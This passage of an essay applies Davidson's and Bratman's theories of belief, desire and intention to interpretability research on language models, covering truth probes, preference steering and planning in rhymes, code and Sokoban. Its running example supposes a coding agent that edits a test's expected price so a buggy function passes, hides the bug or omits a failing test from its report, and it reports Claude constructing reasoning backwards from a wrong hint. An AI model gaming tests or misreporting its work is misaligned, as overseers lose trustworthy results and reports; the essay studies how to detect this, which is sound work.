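The main candidates for belief-like states are truth directions, which are directions in a network's activations that separate true statements from false ones. Early versions failed on coherence because they did not handle negation reliably. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

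Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later partly repaired this, reporting directions that carry over from one kind of statement to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone could explain their results by training a classifier only on the words. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, this classifier scored 0.50, or chance, on negated statements about Spanish translations. The published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama-2, so they were clearly using something besides the wording. They did much worse when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. On that test, the wording classifier got every statement wrong, the smaller model's probe scored 0.07, and the larger model's scored 0.55. This is a failure of coherence, because anyone who believes that seven is larger than two should also believe that two is smaller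 than seven.

As another repair, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies two directions, one that separates true from false whatever the grammar and another that reverses when the sentence contains "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this describes only one stage of the computation. They trained probes at every layer of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is always backwards. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored about 0 on negated statements between layers 4 and 10, then recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one for about 10%. At layer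 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share.

Negation is therefore manageable for simple facts if researchers choose the right layer, but computation is a bigger problem. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version, which a model can solve without counting, scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. Longer statements are also harder in this data, so length may explain some of the decline. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts changed the probes so much that the old and new directions were almost unrelated.

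To tell cheating from misreading in the coding agent's case, we would like to know whether the agent believed that the function rounds prices correctly. It has to work this out from the code and can't simply recall it, as it recalls where Paris is, and truth directions are least reliable for facts that a model has to compute. The agent is also editing a file, and nobody has asked it whether anything is correct. A truth probe trained on encyclopaedia facts would therefore be weak evidence here, whether or not it indicated belief. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) also reports that, across fourteen models, a single direction falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model can't produce increases.

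A probe that finds a belief may not show whose belief it is. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised the individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helps it predict what comes next. In this setting, a truth direction tracks what sort of text the model is reading. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) ran a similar toy experiment on an imaginary encyclopaedia whose authors held conflicting beliefs. A probe could identify the type of author from the model's activations with 98% accuracy. Setting the model's starting state to the average for one type made it write that type's statements 89% of the time.

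A belief-like state may therefore represent what the likely author of the text would believe. For explaining a single act, whose belief it is matters less than whether the state helped cause the act. If the agent changes the test because it is writing as a programmer who thinks the function is correct, that belief is part of the primary reason for the edit. A state that can be decoded but has no effect on the edit is not part of that reason.

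### Evidence for desires

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world but leave open whether the models have desires. They grant that coding agents behave as if they have desires, since these agents divide an objective into subgoals, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. But users supply the goals, each session starts afresh, and an agent's tendencies come from several kinds of training and instruction with no clear order of priority. They worry most that a slight rewording of the prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. One possible reply is that each session creates a different agent with its own desires. Another is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and that rewording the prompt changes only what the model is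 willing to say.

Davidson's account doesn't require a lasting set of desires. He counted even a passing fancy that prompts a single action as a pro-attitude, so the agent's want need only last as long as the edit. The agent can have a pro-attitude even though the programmer supplied its goal, because people also act on instructions, and a sense of duty is a pro-attitude too. Instability is still a serious objection. Under the table above, one want must produce different acts as the agent's beliefs change, and an agent that responds haphazardly to wording won't produce that pattern.

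In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss characters in a simulated town whose goals are sentences in a file. A program feeds these sentences to a language model whenever the character makes plans. One character, whose goal was to organise a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used the answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such a sentence is a desire on theories that define desire by what it disposes an agent to do. The coding agent's instruction to make the test suite pass is the same kind of sentence, and researchers can delete it and run the agent again. But a wish to make broken code look sound is unlikely to be in the prompt, so researchers would have to look for it in the activations.

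An early proposal for recognising a desire there comes from a footnote in Andreas. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. A belief *B* is a part of the agent's state that has high mutual information with its past observations *O*. A desire *D* is independent of those observations but has high mutual information with its actions *A*:

*I(B; O)* is high; *I(D; O) ≈ 0* and *I(D; A)* is high

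This definition reflects the idea that the world shapes an agent's beliefs, while its desires shape what it does to the world. It fits language agents poorly. The coding agent learns its goal by reading the prompt, which is an observation, so the definition would class the goal as a belief. If training had left a model with the same preference for shortcuts on every run, that preference would have no mutual information with anything, because mutual information requires variation. Researchers would have to compare several models to detect it. Mutual information also measures only correlation, so a state could satisfy the definition without causing any action.

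More recent experiments change a model's activations and observe what it chooses. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that steering along one direction shifts a model's choices between immediate and long-term rewards. Changes of the same size in a random direction shifted the choices much less, and not consistently towards either option.

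Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, came closer to creating a want. They gave models two meaningless "zones" and steered activations in a pleasant or unpleasant direction while the model was dealing with one of them. They then switched the steering off and let the model choose a zone. In seven open models, the steering affected the later choice, and stronger steering shifted it more. Some of the effect came through the text, because steering changed what the model wrote about a zone and then read back. But the effect remained when the text was identical and the researchers had altered only the stored activations for earlier tokens, which attention reads from. The effect was almost absent in a model trained only on next-word prediction, and emerged during preference optimisation.

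*The Value Axis* (2026) reports a related effect of preference training. The researchers trained 50 models to pick a particular word from a list, and the word's position on a "value" direction rose, although nothing in the training referred to that direction. The rise carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word. Steering along the same direction also changed how confident the models said they were and how often they backtracked. In Davidson's terms, the direction mixes a preference, which is a pro-attitude, with confidence that one is on the right track, which is closer to a belief. If researchers found the coding agent's edit high on this axis, they couldn't tell whether the agent favoured the edit or thought it correct, so they couldn't distinguish cheating from misreading.

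All three experiments provide good evidence that preference-like states cause choices. To show that such a state works as a desire, researchers would also have to vary the model's beliefs. They could use steering to make one zone attractive, then tell the model that the doors have been swapped, so that choosing that zone now leads to the other one. If the resulting state works as a desire to be in the attractive zone, the model should change its answer. If it keeps naming the same zone, the steering has only made it more likely to give that name, regardless of where the choice leads.

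### An agent that navigates by a map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in an agent with an explicit goal. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It moved one step at a time towards a goal square on a square grid, with the whole grid visible as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floor to mazes. The researchers made 10 grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the agent 10 times on each grid.

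The agent made more mistakes on larger and denser grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. It also seemed to like keys. When it needed a key to open a door, it always collected it. When there was no door to open, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of how games use them. We could call this a stray pro-attitude or a trigger, but we can't tell which from these runs.

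To find the agent's beliefs, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the contents of each square from the model's middle-layer activations. It was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The recovered map was poor on walls but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

The researchers then asked whether the agent's moves made sense on the map decoded from it. This question suits Davidson's account, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right given what the agent believes. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a faulty map rather than a lack of direction towards the goal.

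These percentages are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. The agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map at every grid size, with averages of 86.9% and 82.5% respectively. If the agent acted on the decoded map, we would expect the reverse. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to reducing a blurry map to a single position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, so some of that improvement was inevitable.

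To test this more directly, the researchers made pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the points where they had trained their probes. Copying all layers at once changed the move, either at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer. However, replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is much like giving the model the other grid as input, so it reveals little about which state serves as the belief.

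A probe can thus decode the map, but nobody has yet shown that the agent uses it in the form the probe reads. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. The model may have used the map while reasoning and retained less of it afterwards, in which case researchers looking for the cause of a move would have to intervene earlier.

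### Wanting and believing without planning

Davidson's 1963 account doesn't mention planning, and some very simple systems may satisfy it. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, consider agents that learn by trial and error and have no model of what their actions lead to. Once trained, such an agent looks up an action for each situation. They use a legal definition that closely resembles Davidson's. An agent intends an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They argue that an agent rewarded for an outcome can be said to want it. If an act led to the outcome more often during training, the agent came to choose that act more often, so its experience serves as the belief.

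They admit that this may stretch "belief" too far, since the agent has no idea what its act will do. They suggest that such an agent may have intentions only when we consider it together with its training environment.

A lookup agent has no belief about what its act leads to that we could change without also changing its want. If the act stops producing the outcome, the agent keeps doing it until further training changes the agent. Psychologists use a similar test on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing. If the rat still presses the lever as often as before, they classify the pressing as a habit.

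The coding agent may have a habit of this kind. If training rewarded passing test suites, the agent may have learned to change the expected value whenever a test fails and the file is open to editing. Researchers could check by letting it discover that the suite reads its prices from another file, so that editing this one would have no effect on the test. An agent with the primary reason we described should then leave the file alone, while an agent with a habit would edit it anyway. A transcript without deliberation would not show that the agent lacked such a reason, because Davidson never required people to deliberate before acting for a reason.

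### Causing an act in the wrong way

An act can have a primary reason as its cause and still not be intentional. In a 1973 essay, Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that they cause him to loosen his grip, but he doesn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. For an act to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is.

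A language model agent could make the same kind of slip. Suppose the correct price is 4.35 and a faulty function returns 4.34. The agent wants the tests to pass and works out that writing 4.34 in the test would make them pass, but it repairs the function instead. Later it retypes the test file to tidy the layout and, because 4.34 is still strongly active, writes 4.34 instead of 4.35. If it had lacked the desire or the belief, 4.34 would not have been so active and the slip would not have happened. Researchers who removed either state would therefore see the edit disappear and might conclude that the agent had cheated.

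One common proposal is that attitudes cause an act in the right way when they guide its details. If the climber had believed he had to untie a knot to free himself, his nerves would still have loosened his grip and left the knot tied. If a belief guides a network's output, changing the content of the belief should change the output to match. Researchers could patch in the information that the suite reads a copy of the test in another folder. The agent should then edit the copy if the belief guides its edit. If the edit is a slip, the agent should write 4.34 wherever it types that price, including in files that don't affect the suite.

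Tracing the path could help to explain the result. In the deviant case, we would expect a short path from the features for 4.34 to the output, with nothing on it that represents this line as the place to make the suite pass. In the normal case, the path should run through some representation of where to write and why. But a model often selects a place in a text through attention, and circuit tracing holds attention fixed, so the method is weakest at the step where the two cases differ. Researchers would also have to intervene in the attention calculation. The grid-world results also suggest that the path may be spread over many layers, which makes it hard to block one path and leave the others working.

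Sensitivity to changed beliefs is the better test of the two, but it doesn't fully define the right way for beliefs and desires to cause an act. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions from the brain and stimulates the nerves to produce matching movements. The movements follow the person's beliefs in every detail, but they depend on somebody else's decision. Coding agents raise this problem in practice when one model writes instructions and another carries them out. The second model's edit may track everything the first one believes, but that doesn't settle whose act it was.

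Omissions need the same care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to skip breakfast but skips it only because they forget about it. Similarly, an agent might plan to leave a failing test out of its report, then omit it only because it lost track of the test during a long session.

The experiments can therefore distinguish a guided edit from a slip, and could measure how closely an edit follows the agent's beliefs. They can't determine how much guidance makes an act intentional. Philosophers would have to decide that, and Anscombe would not have expected them to succeed on Davidson's terms, because she denied that carrying out an intention consists in the intention causing the act.

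### Intending without acting

Davidson conceded in 1978 that the 1963 account leaves out pure intending, in which a person intends an act but has taken no step towards it. This affects ordinary acts too, since Davidson saw no reason to deny that the same kind of intention is present once the person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that almost everything people do takes time. Someone halfway through writing a review still has the ending ahead of them, just as they had the whole review ahead before they began.

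Davidson's later account treats an intention as an all-out judgement, which differs from a want. To want something is to see it as desirable in some respect. The coding agent may see changing the price as desirable because the test suite would pass, and undesirable because the bug would remain. To intend the change is to judge it desirable without qualification, after whatever weighing the agent has done. A preference direction that predicts choices could correspond to either the want or the intention. To find out which, researchers would need to test whether the direction tracks attraction or decision in cases where the agent is still drawn to an option it has decided against.

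Tracing an act to a belief and a desire also does not show when the agent decided to act. Suppose the coding agent reads the failing test at step 3 and changes the price at step 30. Researchers may find that the desire and the belief were active at step 30 and caused the edit, but the agent could have decided then or at step 3. If it decided at step 3, every step in between depended on a decision that had not yet produced any edit to explain.

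## Working back from an end to the means

An agent that decided at step 3 to get the test suite to pass would still have to work out how. It could change the expected price, delete the test or switch it off. Bratman argues that settling on an end puts people under pressure to settle on a means too, and calls this demand means-end coherence. Suppose someone intends an end *E*, believes that *E* requires some means *M*, and believes that *M* won't happen unless they now form an intention to do it. It is irrational for them to keep all three attitudes and not intend *M*, so they should intend *M*, give up *E* or revise one of the beliefs.

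The word "now" matters because plans are usually partial. Someone who decides in January to visit Lisbon in July doesn't need to choose a flight that evening. Bratman thinks it sensible to leave such details open, since people have limited time for working things out and will know more later. But they have to fill in the plan in time to make the trip, and doing so produces smaller intentions, such as flying on a Friday and asking for that day off. Someone who merely wishes to see Lisbon is under no such pressure, and wouldn't be irrational for never looking up a flight, even if the wish lasted all their life.

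Researchers can look for this role in a network. A state that represents an end should lead the network to represent the means before the network carries them out.

### Three claims about a later word

Most experiments on language models treat a single word as the end and the words leading up to it as the means. These experiments vary widely in how strong a claim they can support.

The weakest evidence of planning is that a probe can decode a word from the activations before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, even though writing them takes no planning.

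A stronger claim is that something in the earlier activations causes the later word, so that changing those activations changes the word. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning. Forward planning still needn't involve any means to an end, because a model could store a word, generate the other words as it would have anyway, and then put the stored word at the end.

Their other condition, which they call backward planning, is that the representation also shapes the words in between. This is the strongest of the three claims and the only one that resembles choosing a means to an end.

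### A line that ends in "rabbit"

Researchers at Anthropic looked for evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

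The circuit they traced suggested otherwise. Features for the sound of "grab it" were active at the end of the first line. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, these activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped to produce the word itself. (Both candidates were active together, so the model had not obviously committed itself to either.)

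The researchers then changed the activations at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with its ending, since "like a starving" would not lead naturally to "habit". In the circuit, the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like", and this could explain the change. When the researchers instead injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Swapping the planned words for "green" at tokens other than the line break had no effect.

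They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Some lines prepared for the new word well. After a line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other lines hardly prepared for it. The model continued a poem about a bot named Claude with "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% figure is therefore better evidence of forward planning than of backward planning. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either their tools missed the features or the model didn't plan.

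### Writing "an" because "accountant" is coming

It is hard to tell which words in a poem serve the ending. It is easier in Hanna and Ameisen's sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the planned word. They tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All the models were usually right when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", the middle two did better, and the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

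The interventions showed that the features for the planned word, "accountant", help the models choose "an". The researchers then tested whether these features simply raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. They repeated the interventions while holding the models' other features fixed, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped. Much of their effect must therefore pass through intermediate steps, such as features for saying "an".

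Another objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, so choosing "an" is just starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen answer with a different task, in which the model should continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". It is much less plausible that the model stores those two tokens as a unit. The interventions worked on this task too, but they worked less well on a Spanish task where the model had to choose between *el* and *la*.

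Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number of dogs but wrote things like "there are 1 dog". In Bratman's terms, this looks like means-end incoherence, since the models seem to have settled on saying "1" but failed to choose the verb that "1" requires. But when the middle-sized models wrongly avoided "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they got it right. They may not have represented the coming word strongly or early enough to have settled on it as an end, in which case failing to choose the means was not incoherent.

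### Rhymes in open models

Rhyming requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines, then suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme sound and boosted those for a different one. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, so these features evidently help cause the rhyme.

The researchers then tested whether the earlier words in a steered line made the new rhyme more likely. They removed the last word from lines written with and without steering and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words written under steering had not helped. The researchers concluded that even the large models showed little backward planning in couplets.

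The circuits suggest how a model can rhyme without planning the whole line. It writes most of the second line freely. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line make it attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. In a minority of couplets, the model did plan, but only a few words ahead. For example, it represented "night" before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated features of this kind in simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to accommodate the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

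Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found backward planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest of which has one billion parameters. They computed the difference between the average activations for two rhyme sounds and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token. For example, when they steered Gemma 2 9B away from rhyming with "wing", the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

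They then removed the first line and the last word of the second line, and let the model complete what was left. A model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" has no first line to rhyme with, so any tendency to write "trick" must come from the words that remain. All the models returned to the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance.

The results of the two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still retrieve a rhyme sound from it, and this may have hidden a small contribution from the second line. Maar and colleagues removed that source, but a model could pass their test by choosing a suitable phrase just before the end. We would expect both results if most of these models start preparing for the rhyme only in the last few words.

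The position of an intervention also affects what it shows. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The model has to rhyme with the last word, so making the activations for "wing" resemble those for a word like "night" is much like giving the model a different first line. This would change the rhyme even if the model planned nothing in advance. The line break has no sound, so an effect there is better evidence that the model has stored something for later use.

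*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared what models store at the line break with what they use. It tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme far better than probes at later positions in the line, although the rhyme was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing common words. The models therefore seem to store this information because the task calls for a rhyme.

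Ma and Rui then took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from one run into the other and counted how often the model switched to the other rhyme. When they copied activations at the line break, only Gemma-3-27B switched reliably, in up to 63% of completions. With only five pairs of lines, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. In Gemma, the last word's influence fell at around layer 30 while the line break's rose. Copying the outputs of five attention heads produced 90% of the full effect, and copying random heads produced none. In all the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying activations at the line break had little or no effect, even where the probe had done well.

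This is strong evidence of forward planning at the line break in one model. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their result doesn't show that the stored rhyme shaped the rest of the line. They also note that the stored rhyme may have an effect only when researchers insert it, and not when the model runs normally.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported a similar result for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B and later corrected it. The prompt included most of the final line, ending "And found a hidden passage". Swapping rhyme features raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when the swap was made at the prompt's last token. Jacopin first called this token the planning site, by analogy with the line break in Claude. The corrected version adds that the same swap at the line break has no effect in these models. At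 the last token, the model is about to write the rhyme, so it has no words left to choose before it. Hanna and Ameisen's definition would not count this as forward planning, because it requires the planned word to come later than the next token.

### Planned tokens in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) studies code, which is closer to our running example. It defines a model as planning if one of its features meets two conditions. The feature must encode a later token, meaning that its direction favours that token in the output. It must also have precursor influence. To test for this, the researchers subtract the feature at an earlier point and let the model continue. The next token must change, at least one token on the way to the planned one must change, and the planned token must no longer appear. If a feature affects its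 token only at the position just before that token, the model is improvising.

Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so this model improvised a rhyme where Claude had planned one, a difference that readers could not detect from the couplets alone.

The researchers also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model solves. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest as either. One task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, which have the formula *n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6*. Before the model wrote the formula's first bracket, it already had features for the "2" in *(n + 2)*. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model abandoned the formula and incorrectly tried to compute each number by adding 1 to the previous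 one.

This definition is weaker than it looks because it requires the tokens in between to change, but not that they had been helping the model reach the planned one. Any intervention that disrupts a program will change some tokens and may well remove a "2". The researchers set aside cases where the output became nonsense, but a disrupted model can also write a fluent program that is wrong. A comparison with random features would help rule this out, but the definition doesn't require one.

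A result from the base model, which hadn't been through instruction training, is harder to explain as a disturbance, because random damage would be unlikely to repair a program. The model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula.

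Working backwards can also be part of the misconduct. Anthropic gave Claude a hard maths problem and a wrong hint about the answer. Claude sometimes started from the hinted answer and found intermediate steps that would lead to it, which made its written working look like a calculation. The coding agent could similarly justify its edit by starting from the wrong price, 4.34, and inventing a rounding rule that produces it. If researchers found that the wrong price had shaped the reasoning that supposedly led to it, an honest misreading would become much less likely.

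These open models are small compared with those that run today's coding agents, so their limited planning is weak evidence of how far ahead such agents plan. Training may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in next-word training, the text supplies the correct "an" whatever the model predicted, so the model never has to continue from a badly planned word. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output does have to continue from its mistakes, which may lead it to plan more.

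### Networks that play Sokoban

Networks trained by reinforcement to play Sokoban provide much clearer evidence of planning. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. One type of network, called a DRC, carries an internal state from one move to the next and does several rounds of computation before each move. Ashton and Franklin discussed simple agents that merely look up an action for each situation. A DRC, like them, learns without being given a model of what its actions lead to, but it does more than look up actions.

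In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict what would happen at each square of the grid. One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. When drawn as arrows, its predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The researchers could also watch the plan change. In one puzzle, the plan at first was to push a box down a corridor by a short route. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind it for the next push. Over the following rounds of computation, the plan changed to a longer route that would work. The decoded plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

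Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that such a plan predicts moves about 50 steps ahead and grows longer and better over the first few steps. At the start of a puzzle, the network sometimes paces in cycles, which gives it more time to compute. The growing plan resembles the partial plans Bratman describes, which people fill in as they go.

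To test whether the plan controls what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers changed its activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to represent the first move along the long route. In puzzles about where the agent walked, it then took the long route and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. In puzzles about where it pushed a box, the figures were 56% to 81% and 4% to 32%.

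*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) traces how a network of this type builds its plans. The network's internal state contains 96 copies of the grid, called channels, and 59 of them store paths. If a "down" channel is active at some square, the network will push a box down when it reaches that square. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

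The weights between these channels extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Extending a path backwards from a target is working back from an end to the means. Where a path meets an obstacle, the network produces negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing it so that another can form. Because the researchers found this in the weights, their explanation isn't limited to a few chosen puzzles. They also used it to make a prediction. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle.

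### Blocking the means

As with Ward's criterion, the most informative test blocks the usual means. An agent that still intends the end is then under pressure to find another means. A model, however, might write "an" before "accountant" only because it has learned that the two words go together, and that association would not help it find an alternative once "an" is unavailable.

To test this in a network, researchers would identify a representation of the end and one of the chosen means. They would block the means while leaving the end unchanged, and look for a new subgoal in the activations before the network acts on it. They would then repeat the run with the end removed to check that the new subgoal depends on the end. They would also have to confirm that the network had registered the obstacle, because persisting with a means that still seems available is not incoherent.

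| Is the end still active? | Does a new subgoal appear? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, but not when researchers remove the end | The network is responding as means-end coherence demands |
| No | No | The network may have given up the end, which is also coherent |
| Yes | No, even when a new means is due | The network is incoherent, or the "end" was never more than an association |

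The Sokoban studies come closest. Bush and colleagues blocked the short route inside the network, but they also supplied the first step of the long one, so the agent didn't have to find its new means entirely by itself. In their other examples, new walls block the obvious route partway through a puzzle, and the agent still forms a workable plan. Taufeeque and colleagues' account of how obstacles erase paths explains how this could happen. To complete the test, researchers would remove a target from the network's activations after blocking the route, and check that no new route to it forms. Even then, the network could show only part of what Bratman describes. Its training gave it one end, getting the boxes onto the targets, and it has no obvious way to give that up when pursuing it demands too much.

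None of the language-model experiments above runs the full test, though some come close. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude completed the rhyme with "habit" instead, but "habit" was already active and only had to take over. When they injected "green", Claude built a line around the new word and the rhyme was lost. Claude may no longer have had rhyming as an end, or the injection may have overpowered that end. Gemma's switch from a formula to a step-by-step method also looks like a change of means. But the researchers had not identified a representation of the end, so they could not check whether the new method depended on one.

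A better experiment with the couplet would suppress both "rabbit" and "habit" and inject nothing. If rhyming is an end for the model, features for a third rhyme should become active, and they should disappear when researchers also suppress the rhyme sound. Researchers could run a simpler test on the accountant sentence by forcing the model to write "a" and seeing whether it still gets to "accountant" another way, such as by writing "a qualified accountant". The features for "qualified" should then depend on those for "accountant".

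For the coding agent, researchers could return to the read-only test file and examine the agent's activations after it discovers that it can't edit the file. If the agent was cheating, a new subgoal such as skipping the test should appear, and it should disappear when researchers remove the representation of a passing suite. If the agent had misread the task, skipping the test would not serve its end, so it should look for a way to unlock the file or tell the programmer that the price is out of date. Researchers could use the same method to check whether the agent also works to keep the bug hidden, which is part of Bratman's test for distinguishing intended effects from side effects.

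## Settling on one option and ruling out others

An agent can work out how to achieve an end only if it has settled on that end and doesn't keep reconsidering it in the process. Bratman calls this commitment, and it is his main reason for thinking that an intention is more than a person's strongest desire.

Suppose someone wants to go to the library at noon more than they want to do anything else then. When noon comes, they may still be considering a concert instead, because having a strongest desire doesn't settle what to do. If they intend to go to the library, they treat the question as settled and no longer weigh the concert against it. When they see that it is noon, they go.

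Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people make such commitments instead of deciding everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time, which people often lack when they have to act. They also need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. For example, if one spouse plans to meet the other's flight on Sunday, it helps if neither reconsiders the plan on Saturday.

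An intention therefore has to resist reconsideration, sometimes even when reconsidering would lead to a different choice. In Bratman's example, someone has chosen a play over a piano concert. At the theatre they find that the tickets cost more than expected, or learn that they could hear a string quartet instead. They might change their mind if they reconsidered, but reconsidering would take time and could upset other arrangements, so it can be reasonable just to buy the ticket. But if they came to believe they couldn't see the play at all, they would have to reconsider.

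Intentions also limit what people consider. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening and needs a way to get to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without comparing it with the other options. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a taxi or a bus after the meeting.

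This screening, or option filtering, is based on the requirement that people's plans be consistent, meaning that they could carry out all of them together if their beliefs were true. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch. That plan is inconsistent with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan to buy the book, since they could use a credit card. Desires need not be consistent in this way, so a person can rationally want both an expensive lunch and a book even if they can't afford both.

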